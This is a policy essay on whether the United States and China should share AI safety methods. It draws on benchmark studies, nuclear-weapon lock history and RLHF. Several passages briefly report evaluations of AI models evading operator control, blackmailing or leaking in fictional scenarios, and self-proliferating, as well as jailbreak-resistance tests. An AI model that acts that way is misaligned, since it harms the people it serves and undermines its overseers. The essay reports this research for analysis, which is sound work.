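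Limiting exchange to these topics would exclude much of the work that makes models safer. The Carnegie Endowment says that tests for extreme risks are immature in both countries and that talks could help each side learn to run them, for example by comparing how to organize red teams. It also argues that adopting the same safety measures matters far less than both countries getting better at building safe AI. Governments can agree on a red line for AI-assisted cyberattacks without exchanging technical secrets, but the agreement will do little good if a laboratory's tests cannot detect when its model has crossed that line.

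## The case for weighing safety gained against capability given away

Elmgren prefers to avoid technical exchange because so many safety methods also add some capability. But a rule against sharing any method that adds capability would have ruled out sharing even the weapon lock. Locks let the American military disperse its weapons more freely in a crisis, and Soviet commanders stood to gain the same freedom. A defender of the decision to discuss the locks would say that they did far more to prevent an unauthorized launch than to help Soviet forces fight. This defense compares the two effects instead of requiring that safety be strictly separable from capability.

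Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, makes the same comparison for AI. He is the China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment who imagined the technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. He shares some of Elmgren's worry, and in certain areas he sees "a fine line" between working out how to test for a capability and working out how to build it. He would tilt the exchange heavily toward techniques that add safety and watch the balance closely. If direct technical exchange still looks too risky, he would discuss broader approaches to testing instead.

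### AI safety in parallel

Sheehan calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". He doubts that the United States and China can agree on binding limits now, so he expects each government to choose its own safety measures regardless of what the other does. Contact between them would make systems in both countries safer and let each side see what precautions the other takes. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's safeguards will tend to assume that it has none, which gives them a reason to hurry.

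The two countries would share information about emerging threats and their best practices for detecting and reducing dangerous capabilities. Sheehan thinks tests for new dangers would be among the most valuable things to share, such as tests of whether a model can discover novel pathogens or deliberately evade its operator's control. He opposes loosening American export controls on chips in return for more Chinese safety work, because he thinks a government that treats safety work as a concession will do it badly.

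These talks do not require trust. An American official cannot verify a Chinese official's statement that Beijing takes a risk seriously, but Sheehan thinks that over a long conversation, each side can often tell whether the other has thought seriously about the problem. This is a reason to keep some technical content in the talks, since a detailed testing plan is harder to fake than a general expression of concern.

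He also warns that the American lead in safety research may not last and that the next breakthrough could come from China. American officials who insist on strict separability should therefore consider how they would fare if Beijing applied the same rule to them.

### Advancing protection faster than danger

Sheehan's ratio resembles an older idea, differential technological development. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002 trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He doubted that anyone could permanently ban a technology with large commercial potential, but thought governments could influence which technologies arrive first.

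Sandberg argues in *Differential Technology Development* that the order in which technologies are developed matters. If people had developed vaccines before they began long sea voyages, he says, they could have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas. He counts PALs and seat belts among the technologies that make other technologies safer. He considers AI a very clear case for developing safety technologies first, because powerful AI could be disastrous if it arrives before anyone knows how to make it safe.

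Sharing a safety method changes when the recipient gets safeguards relative to when it builds dangerous models. Suppose a method gives a rival laboratory a safeguard a year earlier and also brings its next model forward by a week. The laboratory then has the safeguard 51 weeks earlier relative to that model, even though sharing the method gave away some capability.

Sandberg identifies conditions under which the strategy works, and AI meets only some of them. The strategy works best when the protective technology acts directly on the problem, because people can then predict its effects. Predictions are much less reliable for general-purpose technologies such as AI. He also expects opposition to the strategy when one side's gain is the other's loss, or when people believe it is. An American official who sees every Chinese advance as an American loss will object to the 2 percent however large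 the gain in safety.

Bostrom thought it mattered who received a technology. In his original passage, reprinted in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024), he wrote that advances that help attack and defense equally are neutral for security, but advantageous when responsible countries make them and widen their lead over potential enemies. By that reasoning, giving the same advance to an enemy does some harm, which the sharer has to weigh against the gain in safety.

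Nielsen himself complains that people often cannot agree on which technologies are protective. Many analysts feared that Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, though it looked purely defensive, would make the United States less afraid of retaliation and so more willing to strike first. Alignment methods raise the same dispute. A technique that keeps military AI agents within their orders would prevent accidents, but it might also make a government more willing to use those agents.

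The kind of capability matters as well as the amount. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends spreading dual-use technology widely when it favors defenders, and restricting it when it favors attackers and could cause a catastrophe. It gives critical infrastructure as an example where attackers have the advantage, because operators may leave software unpatched for years when they cannot interrupt the service. A 2 percent improvement in finding software flaws could therefore do more damage than a 2 percent improvement in translation.

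Sandberg describes the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when any one of several parties can take a step that affects everyone. Even if they all mean well, some will misjudge the consequences, and the most optimistic party will act. If five laboratories know the same safety method, four can decide that publishing it would give away too much capability, and the fifth can still publish it. The same situation helps when sharing is a good idea, because only one laboratory has to recognize that it is.

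### A rule, and an illustration with Sheehan's numbers

One rule is to share a safety method if the expected harm it averts exceeds the sharer's strategic loss from making its rival stronger, plus any added accident risk. Expected harm is the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do to the sharer. Accident risk can rise because a more capable system can do more damage when it fails.

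The numbers that follow are only an illustration. Suppose "25 percent safer" means that the technique multiplies the recipient's accident risk by 0.75. Suppose also that each 1 percent of extra capability raises that risk by a fraction *k*. With an uplift of 2 percent, the new risk as a share of the old one is:

0.75 × (1 + 2*k*)

If each 1 percent of capability adds 1 percent to the risk, then *k* is 0.01 and the result is 0.765. The risk has fallen by 23.5 percent, so the uplift has cancelled very little of the gain. To cancel all of it, 1 + 2*k* would have to equal about 1.33, which means each 1 percent of capability would have to add about 17 percent to the risk, or about 15 percent if the increases compound.

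This would make accident risk extremely sensitive to capability, since a model that became 6 percent more capable would be twice as likely to cause an accident. That might happen near a threshold, such as when a small improvement first allows a model to copy itself to outside computers, but it seems unlikely for most improvements. Sheehan's technique therefore passes easily on accident risk alone.

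Sharing a safety technique can still leave the sharer worse off if it helps the rival overtake it. Suppose an accident would do the sharer 1,000 units of harm and has a 4 percent chance of happening, so the expected harm is 40 units. The technique averts a quarter of that, or 10 units, and the uplift adds back 0.6, which leaves a gain of 9.4. Now suppose that being overtaken by the rival would do the sharer 500 units of harm. Whether sharing is worthwhile then depends on how much the uplift raises the chance of being overtaken.

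| Chance of an accident | Added chance of being overtaken | Net harm averted | Strategic cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | 1 percentage point | 9.4 | 5 | Share |
| 4 percent | 3 percentage points | 9.4 | 15 | Withhold |
| 1 percent | 1 percentage point | 2.35 | 5 | Withhold |

The technique is the same in all three rows, so two officials could agree about exactly what it does and still disagree about sharing it, because one thinks accidents are more likely or the race is closer. A 2 percent uplift would matter most between rivals who are nearly level.

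In *a note about differential technological development*, a LessWrong post, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares says he occasionally hears researchers argue that their work is good on balance because it advances alignment more than capability. He thinks most such work does more harm than good. He asks readers to imagine that alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people working at once can do 900 of them, but the other 100 consist of four projects that each take 25 years, however many people join. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish. Work that brings it two years closer leaves only 24 years, so the four long projects can't be finished in time, even if that work completes the other 900 person-years.

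One commenter replies that Soares should say how large the effect is, since almost everything people do changes the timing of AI a little and other consequences often matter more. Another points out that his argument assumes success requires a complete theory of alignment. If practical methods are good enough to align each generation of models, researchers could use those models to help align the next.

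The argument is strongest when a safety method makes the world's most advanced AI more capable. Sharing a method that the leader already uses would mainly help the rival catch up, although a closer rival might make the leader hurry. If Lifland and colleagues are right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, no 25-year research project will finish in time, and the argument now applies to research that needs a few more uninterrupted months.

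### Finding the capability in a safety score

To apply the rule to a real method, a sharer has to measure safety and capability separately, which is difficult because many safety tests also reward general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied how much the two overlap in *Safetywashing*, named for the practice of presenting capability improvements as safety progress.

The researchers began with 26 chat models and 12 standard ability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They arranged the scores in a grid, with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. They then rescaled every column to the same average and spread so that a benchmark with widely scattered scores wouldn't dominate the result.

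They then used principal component analysis, a statistical technique that weights the columns to spread the models out as much as possible. If models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at medicine and reading, one weighted total can capture most of the differences among them. Here it captured about 71 percent of the variation. Ren and colleagues called each model's total its capabilities score. Llama-3 70B, a large model from Meta, scored 4.58, and Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a small Chinese model, scored −7.56.

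Finally, Ren and colleagues ran the same models on safety benchmarks, adjusted the scoring so that higher always meant safer, and measured how closely the safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. They treated anything below 40 percent as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other.

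| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as graded by AI models | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment by age, gender and race | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
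| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability, so a developer could raise its score on any of them just by training a bigger model. A developer that saw a 25 percent improvement on TruthfulQA would therefore not know whether it had found a safety method to share or a way to make models smarter. Jailbreak resistance is a better measure here because more capable models did not do better on it. The negative correlations show that some dangers grow with capability, so a shared method that makes a recipient's models more capable may also make them more dangerous in ways the method does not address.

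Ren and colleagues found that plausible arguments predicted these results poorly. BBQ, a test of social bias, contains ambiguous questions, which give the model too little information to answer, and clearer questions, which it can answer from the text. Scores on the ambiguous questions had a correlation of −37.3 percent with capability, and scores on the clearer ones had a correlation of 76.8 percent, so anyone who classed all bias research as separable from capability, or all of it as entangled, would have been wrong about one of the two sets. Experts who rate entire areas of safety research by how risky they are to share could make the same mistake.

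### Later studies with newer models

The models in *Safetywashing* date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than today's, so the pattern might not hold for newer models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks of safety and capability. They found that several kinds of safety benchmark, including those for ethics and bias, were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to other safety benchmarks of the same kind. Their findings held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

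Tests of refusal were an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, but benchmarks for the two behaviors measured different things. Desai and colleagues also found that how a benchmark is scored can matter more than what it tests. Benchmarks that used an AI model as the judge tended to rank models similarly even when their subjects differed. Some of the overlap between safety and capability scores may therefore come from the format of the tests.

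Results for agents are less consistent. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) combined two knowledge tests into a capability score for models released in 2024 and 2025. On a scale from −1 to 1, the score had a correlation of 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, so more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse in those scenarios. The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when the team expanded the group from 21 models to 40. The team also found a strong trade-off between two safety benchmarks among seven models, but it disappeared when they looked at 18.

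*Safetywashing* has a similar weakness, because its correlations describe a particular set of models. If developers began removing knowledge of biological weapons from their strongest models, the correlation of −87.5 percent could shrink or turn positive without any change to the benchmark.

The choice of capability measure matters too. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and a model's disinclination toward dangerous behavior in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation. This suggests that making models smarter does not by itself make them safer. But the study measured capability by Chatbot Arena scores, which Ren and colleagues had classed as a measure of alignment. Both choices are reasonable, since people prefer both helpful answers and clever ones. The same score can therefore count as either safety or capability in Sheehan's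 ratio.

### Testing one method on one model

Even a perfect correlation between safety and capability across models would not show what a particular method adds to a particular model. Suppose a small company's model scores 40 on capability and 30 on safety, while a large company's model scores 80 and 70. Both scores rise together, but the large company may also have used a safety method that the small one lacked. If the large company's model would have scored 80 on capability and 35 on safety without the method, then the method added 35 points of safety and no capability, which would make it fully separable from capability despite the correlation.

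The opposite mistake is also possible. Jailbreak resistance has a low correlation with capability, but a developer might improve it by training a model to reason more carefully about every request, which could also make the model better at mathematics. Anyone who relied on the benchmark's low correlation when deciding whether to share the method would overlook that gain in capability.

A more direct test compares the same model with and without the method. The sharer could carry it out as follows:

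1. Make two copies of one model and train them with the same computing power and the same ordinary data. Use the safety method on only one copy.
2. Measure both on safety tests and on capability tests, with equal effort at elicitation. The differences between the copies are the safety gain and the capability uplift.
3. Repeat the training several times and on models of different sizes, because a difference of 2 percent could easily be chance.

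The comparison would also reveal an alignment tax, which would appear as a negative uplift.

A benchmark that is misleading across models can still be useful when the model is held constant. The Brier score measures how closely a model's stated confidence matches what turns out to be true, and lower is better. It combines errors in confidence with a penalty for uncertainty. Suppose one model is right 90 percent of the time and always says it is 90 percent sure, while another is right 60 percent of the time and always says it is 60 percent sure. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the penalty is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second, so the more accurate model gets the better score. This is why Ren and colleagues found a 95.5 percent correlation between Brier scores and accuracy in chat models. They note that the score may work well for comparing techniques on a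 single model. If a technique changes only the model's stated confidence and not its answers, any improvement in the score comes from better calibration.

Ren and colleagues do not expect researchers to keep to such comparisons voluntarily. Holding the model constant is common practice in some areas, but they observe that later work often drops such norms because developers under pressure to report better results can get them by using a stronger model. They prefer benchmarks that exclude capability by design. This is good advice for a field with thousands of researchers, but a government deciding whether to share one method could require the comparison first.

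Both the safety gained and the capability given away should be measured against the recipient's current practice. If a Chinese laboratory already has a technique nearly as good as the American one, sharing the American technique adds less of both than a test on a model without any such technique would suggest. An American laboratory could measure the difference for some recipients before sharing its method. Moonshot, for example, lets anyone download the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the laboratory could apply the method to that model and see what changes. This would work for methods that adjust a finished model. Testing a method that must be used from the start of training would be much more expensive, because the laboratory would have to train two models from scratch, and it would also have to guess at the recipient's training recipe.

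## Whether the nuclear record supports the separability condition

The lock that Americans described to the Soviet Union in the early 1960s was a coded switch that an engineer could add to almost any warhead. American designers made it harder to defeat over the following decades, and the later versions would have been much harder to explain to a rival without also explaining the warhead. In the 1990s and 2000s, the United States had to decide whether to share similarly complex safety devices with China, Pakistan and Russia. Those decisions test the separability condition harder than the early lock does, because almost any rule would have allowed the United States to share that lock.

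### From a simple switch to part of the weapon

Engineers labeled each generation of PAL with a letter. The State Department's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) lists several early types, and Nuclear Weapon Archive, an online reference work, describes how they differ.

| Category | Code | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| A | One code of four digits | A coded switch in the arming circuit |
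| B | One code of four digits | Control from an aircraft cockpit; later models limited wrong guesses |
| C | One code of six digits | Lockout after too many wrong guesses |
| D | Several codes of six digits | Separate codes for different groups of weapons; protection against tampering |
| F | Twelve digits | Partly electronic operation; protection against tampering |

A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities. A thief who could enter one every ten seconds would get through them all in about 28 hours. A limit on wrong guesses prevents this. With a limit of ten, the thief's chance of opening the lock is 1 in 1,000 for a four-digit code, 1 in 100,000 for six digits and 1 in 100 billion for twelve.

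These improvements did not make the lock harder to share, because a designer can lengthen a code or count wrong guesses without knowing anything about the explosive. Stopping a thief who wires around the lock is more difficult. Designers put later PALs deep inside the weapon, and on Category D and F weapons they added the protection that ruins the weapon if someone tampers with it or enters too many false codes. The designer of such protection has to know how the warhead works to choose which parts to ruin, make sure that ruining them can't cause a nuclear explosion, and keep an ordinary jolt from triggering the protection.

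At least one writer has suggested that the codes on some Category D weapons could also change the size of the explosion. If so, the lock had become one of the controls on the weapon's performance.

An environmental sensing device (ESD) is more closely tied to the weapon than any lock. The ESD must sense the conditions of a real flight before the warhead can arm. A missile warhead should undergo strong acceleration, then free fall, then deceleration as it reenters the atmosphere. Nuclear Weapon Archive also lists temperature and pressure, and states that the effects must occur in the right order and within set limits. A warhead in a truck crash undergoes one sharp jolt, so it stays unarmed.

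The limits that make an ESD work also describe the missile. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an ESD waits until it has felt an acceleration of 60 meters per second squared for 60 seconds. Multiplying the two gives a speed of 3,600 meters per second, ignoring gravity and air resistance. Over flat ground, a projectile launched at that speed and at the best angle would travel the square of its speed divided by the acceleration of gravity:

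3,600² / 9.8 ≈ 1,320,000 meters, or about 1,300 kilometers

A careful designer would set the limit somewhat below the missile's real performance, so a rival who learned the limit would know a rough minimum for the missile's range. The ESD therefore fails the disclosure test. It also fails the fitting test, because a device set for an American missile would be useless on a Chinese one. To adapt it, Chinese engineers would have to tell the Americans how their missile flies or learn enough from them to set the limits themselves.

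In modern American designs, the ESD is also part of a larger safety system. The components that fire the warhead sit inside a sealed region, and power can reach them only through two switches called strong links. The operator's code closes one, and the conditions of flight close the other. Engineers want each switch to fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 accidents, so that both fail in fewer than 1 in a million. That figure holds only if the switches fail independently. To rule out a fire that melts both at once, an engineer has to know how fire and impact affect the whole weapon.

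### Four decisions about sharing

Ding's study compares four cases to explain why the United States shared some safety technologies with rivals and withheld others. Using archives and 20 interviews, he looks at how complex each technology was and how strong the ties were between the two countries' technical experts.

In his account, a simple technology can be shared as an idea, with little contact between engineers. A complex one depends on tacit knowledge, so engineers from both countries have to work on it together, which they will do only if earlier contact has given them reason to trust each other.

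| Recipient | Technology | Technical ties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Simple | Weak | Shared |
| China, 1990–1999 | Complex | Too weak | Withheld |
| Pakistan | Complex | Too weak | Withheld |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Strong | Shared |

A device can become more complex without becoming more entangled with the weapon. For example, a twelve-digit code is more complex than a four-digit one, but a rival would learn nothing more about the warhead from it. In the devices Ding studied, complexity and entanglement mostly went together, because the complexity came from building the device into the weapon.

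American weapons scientists made nine visits to China in the 1990s. The visits let experts meet but did not lead to joint work on complex safety devices, which the United States withheld.

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and its arsenal became a more urgent American concern after the attacks of September 2001. Pakistani officials wanted the concept behind the devices, while American engineers asked about the design of Pakistan's weapons. The engineers had a good technical reason to ask, since nobody can fit a complex device to an unknown warhead, but a Pakistani official could easily have taken the questions for spying. The United States withheld the devices from Pakistan as well.

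The United States did share with Russia, through the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, which the two governments created in 1994 and which lasted until 2007. In one of its projects, TOBOS, experts from both countries worked on monitoring containers for nuclear weapons. American and Russian laboratories had begun cooperating after the Soviet Union collapsed, when both governments worried about the security of Russian warheads and nuclear material.

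If the separability condition held strictly, the United States would have refused to share the technology with Russia, as it refused China and Pakistan, because the technology was complex and the work brought engineers close to each other's weapons. If Ding has classified the Russian case correctly, a country can sometimes share entangled technology when its scientists and those of the recipient trust each other.

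The result depends on whether the Russian technology counts as separable. TOBOS is a monitor on a container and stays outside the warhead, so it looks easier to separate from the weapon than an ESD or a Category F lock, though its designers would still need to know something about how the weapons travel and which electronics can safely operate near them. If the Russian technology is separable, the United States shared separable technology in two cases and withheld entangled technology in the other two, in line with the condition. This reading is less likely because the exchange covered more than TOBOS, but with only four cases, reclassifying one can reverse the result.

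### What recipients are afraid of

The separability condition is written from the sharer's point of view and mainly addresses leaks. Ding found that recipients were just as worried. They feared exposing their own weapons, and they feared that an American device might contain a hidden switch. A state that relies on nuclear weapons to deter an attack can't accept even a small chance that another government could turn them off.

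A sealed device would protect the sharer's secrets, because the recipient could use it without learning how it works, but the recipient would have to wire a foreign device that it could not inspect into its own warheads. Opening the device to reassure the recipient would reveal those secrets. The recipient can avoid the problem by building the device itself from a general description, as Soviet engineers could have done with the first PALs and as Pakistani officials apparently hoped to do, though a general description may not be enough for a complex device.

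Negative guidance is a compromise between describing a device and supplying one. The sharer tells recipients whether their design is on the right track but doesn't give them a design. American weapons scientists first used the technique with France. A French engineer could describe a planned component, and an American could indicate that the approach would not work. The French then built what they chose from their own parts, so they had no reason to fear a hidden switch.

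The sharer still gives away some information. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of designs that the recipient has to consider, so 20 well-chosen questions could in principle pick one design out of about a million. Real questions are less efficient, but a rival that learns which approaches fail can save months of work. In 1999, an American panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah similarly judged that China had probably used stolen information to guide its own warhead designs instead of copying American ones, and that the information had helped it "focus down critical paths".

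Negative guidance also requires the recipient to describe its design first. France was an ally and could accept this. Pakistan, whose officials did not want to discuss their weapons, would have found it much harder.

### What happened with China

*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker 2026) is an insider's account that can be checked against Ding's Chinese case. Siegfried Hecker directed the Los Alamos laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and proposed much of the cooperation he describes, so he has an interest in defending it. His account supports Ding's view that technical ties mattered, but it also suggests that the American government was largely responsible for the weakness of those ties.

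China asked for help with PALs well before the 1990s. Harold Agnew, the physicist who had told the American sentry to shoot the bomb, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur in 1982, after retiring as director of Los Alamos. His hosts asked for PAL technology, and he took the request to Washington. Officials at the Department of Energy refused, citing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. Agnew considered the refusal very shortsighted.

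The Chinese weapons program was more open to visitors than Ding's general point about recipients suggests. Agnew had free access to the test site, walked through its tunnels and took rock samples home for Los Alamos to analyze. In 1990, five Americans visited Lop Nur and several weapons laboratories, and their hosts knew that three of them worked on foreign intelligence analysis. Four years later, a Chinese delegation asked to see the American test site in Nevada, and the Department of Energy refused. Fear of exposure may explain the failure in Pakistan, but in China's case the Americans seem to have been more guarded than the Chinese.

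China also needed safer weapons. In a 1994 paper for the Department of Energy, Hecker and his colleagues concluded that Chinese designers had concentrated on reliability and depended on careful handling for safety. The warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, so an accidental detonation at a single point in the explosive could produce a significant nuclear yield. They also seemed to lack insensitive high explosives, which are much less likely to go off in an accident.

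Both features belong to the warhead itself, so they are harder to separate from its design than any lock. China's testing shows how closely safety and capability can be connected. Its scientists told Hecker that they needed a few more nuclear tests for safety improvements before a test ban took effect. Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher whose history of the program Hecker cites, writes that the tests of the 1990s led to warheads that were lighter and smaller as well as safer. China says it demonstrated insensitive explosives in the last of these tests, in July 1996. An American who helped with those explosives might have had trouble avoiding the rest of the design.

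Hecker visited China's main weapons laboratory in October 1994 and recommended a program that would begin with basic science, which he regarded as the best place to build trust, and would also include the security of nuclear materials and the safety of weapons. The State Department limited the program to nonproliferation and safeguards, and officials from six departments and offices supervised it. They worried about Chinese espionage and China's possible links to weapons programs in Pakistan and North Korea. A Chinese physicist who had arranged many of the visits had advised Hecker to come either as a scientist or as an official, with "no mixing". Under the new arrangement, American scientists needed officials' approval for their contacts, and Los Alamos lost its close relationships with Chinese weapons researchers.

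Ding treats weak technical ties with China as a reason the United States did not share complex devices. In Hecker's account, Washington's distrust came first, and it both weakened those ties and ruled out work on weapons safety. The weak ties may still have mattered, but they were partly a result of political distrust, so the two explanations are not independent.

The program that survived came close to meeting the separability condition. It mainly covered nuclear material protection and accounting, which means guarding plutonium and uranium and keeping an exact count of them. A country can learn to do this without discussing warhead design. In June 1998, American and Chinese experts spent a week in Beijing demonstrating how the equipment could work together at a civilian institute. That decade, the United States shared this fairly separable technology with China but withheld entangled ones.

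Even separable cooperation was politically fragile. In 1999, a congressional committee led by Representative Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen designs for advanced American warheads. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, explain that the committee accused China of using the laboratory program to gather intelligence, a charge independent experts disputed, and that China's weapons establishment then suspended contact. When the two sides tried to resume cooperation in the 2000s, a Chinese general demanded a letter stating that the earlier work had been legal and had benefited both countries. The head of the American nuclear weapons agency could get agreement that the work had been legal, but other Bush administration officials would not accept that it had been beneficial.

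Civilian cooperation continued, and Hecker believes it greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, though he admits in the same account that he isn't sure how much the weapons complex adopted. This uncertainty is a drawback of sharing only what is separable, because the Americans taught good practice to the civilian institutes but could no longer observe the organization that had the warheads.

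The 1994 paper suggested that Russia might already have given China some help with PALs. This was only an opinion, but if it was right, the American refusal kept very little from China. It would also fit poorly with Ding's theory that sharing a complex device requires trust, because the Chinese and Russian weapons institutes had resumed contact only in 1992, after decades of separation, and would have had about two years to build that trust. The theory could still hold if Russia shared a simple early lock, or if the scientists drew on relationships from the 1950s. Hecker doesn't know what kind of help it was, so the episode can't settle whether the theory is right.

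### Other explanations for the Russian case

Russia differed from China in its testing experience as well as in the strength of its ties. The Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests, the United States 1,054 and China about 45. Hecker describes the cooperation with Russia as between peers, and says that China would clearly have had more to learn. An American safety engineer who let slip a fact about warhead design would probably have told a Russian colleague something he already knew, but could have saved a Chinese designer a test.

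The uplift test explains this difference without appealing to trust, if uplift is measured against what the recipient already has. On this reading, the United States shared with Russia because it had less to lose, and the separability condition needs only a small correction to how uplift is measured.

The danger was also greater in Russia. The Soviet collapse left weapons and nuclear material in a country with severe economic and political problems, and Washington was willing to accept more risk to keep them secure. Hecker had expected similar turmoil in China's weapons complex when he first visited in 1994, but did not find it. American law and treaty obligations also differed by recipient, and those differences alone could explain some of the outcomes, regardless of complexity or trust.

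Four decisions by one government aren't enough to separate these causes. A stronger test would include other sharers, such as Russia in its dealings with China, and a case in which two rivals had strong technical ties but the sharer still refused. Ding's comparison also addresses why the United States shared or withheld a technology, not whether sharing was wise. Judging that would require knowing whether the exchange made Russian weapons safer and whether it also made them more capable.

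### The cost of building trust

Ding's Russian case supports RAND's argument that experts should stay in contact now so they can cooperate later. But contact can also transfer capability, even when everyone obeys the rules.

Hecker came to think that Chinese weapons scientists were more interested in how American laboratories worked than in the details of particular weapons. He thinks they were right, because knowing how to run a good laboratory stays useful much longer than facts about a weapon, which soon go out of date. Scientists who returned to China from American universities and laboratories brought back more disciplined ways of running experiments and better ways of checking computer models against the results. Hu Side, a former head of China's main weapons laboratory, told Hecker openly in 2004 that joint work on basic science would help China improve its science at lower cost.

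The tacit knowledge that helps an engineer install a complex safety device therefore overlaps with the knowledge that makes a weapons laboratory better at its main job. A sharer that builds strong ties to pass on entangled technology risks helping the recipient build better weapons, but it can also learn about the recipient's program. Hecker's 1994 visit gave the United States a better view of the Chinese weapons program than it had ever had, and much of that view disappeared when the exchanges ended.

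Official cooperation between the United States and China on nuclear security is weak again. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says strategic competition has derailed it. Experts from the two countries still meet, most recently in July 2026 at a training center outside Beijing that their governments opened together in 2016.

One of these unofficial programs avoided most of the worry about leaks. In workshops between 2014 and 2020, Stanford researchers and Chinese nuclear experts discussed which terrorist threats to prepare for and what a security system would have to do, but left the design of the equipment to each country. Brandt and Hecker explain that China could by then build whatever systems it considered essential, so it no longer needed devices from the United States.

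Complexity depends on the recipient. Sharing a safety device with China would have taken years of joint work in 1994, but might now take only a clear statement of what the device should do. Similarly, a leading Chinese AI laboratory can often rebuild a method from a short published description. It would need less help fitting the method to its own models, but it would also learn more from the same description.

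## Whether RLHF can be separated from capability

People who doubt that safety methods can be separated from capability often cite RLHF. Bucknall and colleagues give it as their example of a safety technique with capability externalities. Researchers published the method years ago, so a Chinese laboratory can use it without anyone's permission. A developer can still decide whether to share parts of its own RLHF work, such as the ratings it has collected or the model that predicts them. Sharing some of these parts would transfer much more capability than sharing others.

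### How RLHF works

OpenAI's version of RLHF became the standard one. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to turn GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages, which is different from doing what a user asks. When the team asked in French for a story about a time-traveling frog, GPT-3 wrote more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote about the frog.

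The training had three steps.

1. **Demonstrations.** About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. **Comparisons.** Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. OpenAI used rankings for 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and produces a single score.
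3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Ranking is an efficient way to collect opinions, because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. For each pair, training tries to make this quantity small:

loss = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂))

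Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ is the answer the contractor preferred, *y*₂ is the other answer, and *r* is the reward model's score. The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*) turns the difference between the scores into a probability that the contractor prefers *y*₁. If the reward model scores the preferred answer one point higher, the probability is 73 percent and the loss is 0.31. If it scores that answer one point lower, the probability is 27 percent and the loss is 1.31, so training changes the weights more.

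In the third step, the model tries to maximize the score minus a penalty:

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*))

The term π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model now gives answer *y*, and π₀ is the probability before reinforcement learning. The number β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the original model. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as likely loses about 0.3 points. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates people's preferences, and even the contractors agreed with each other only about 73 percent of the time. Without it, the model can drift toward strange answers that score well but that people dislike.

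If OpenAI had wanted a rude assistant, the contractors would have written different demonstrations and ranked the answers differently, and the reward model would have learned different scores. Both formulas and the PPO algorithm would have stayed the same, because they work whatever values the scores reward. The demonstrations teach skills as well as values, since a good answer to a programming question also shows how to program.

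### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

OpenAI's contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time. In tasks such as summarizing a text, InstructGPT made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

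Some of this improvement was in safety and some was in following instructions. InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic passages than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but it was more toxic than GPT-3 when prompted to be toxic. It usually followed instructions even if the result could cause harm.

People found the small model more useful than the large one, though it did not have more knowledge. Training the largest InstructGPT took under 2 percent of the computing power that OpenAI had spent on GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF did more to make models helpful than a hundredfold increase in size. If usefulness counts as capability, anyone deciding in 2022 whether to share RLHF would have had to conclude that it failed the uplift test.

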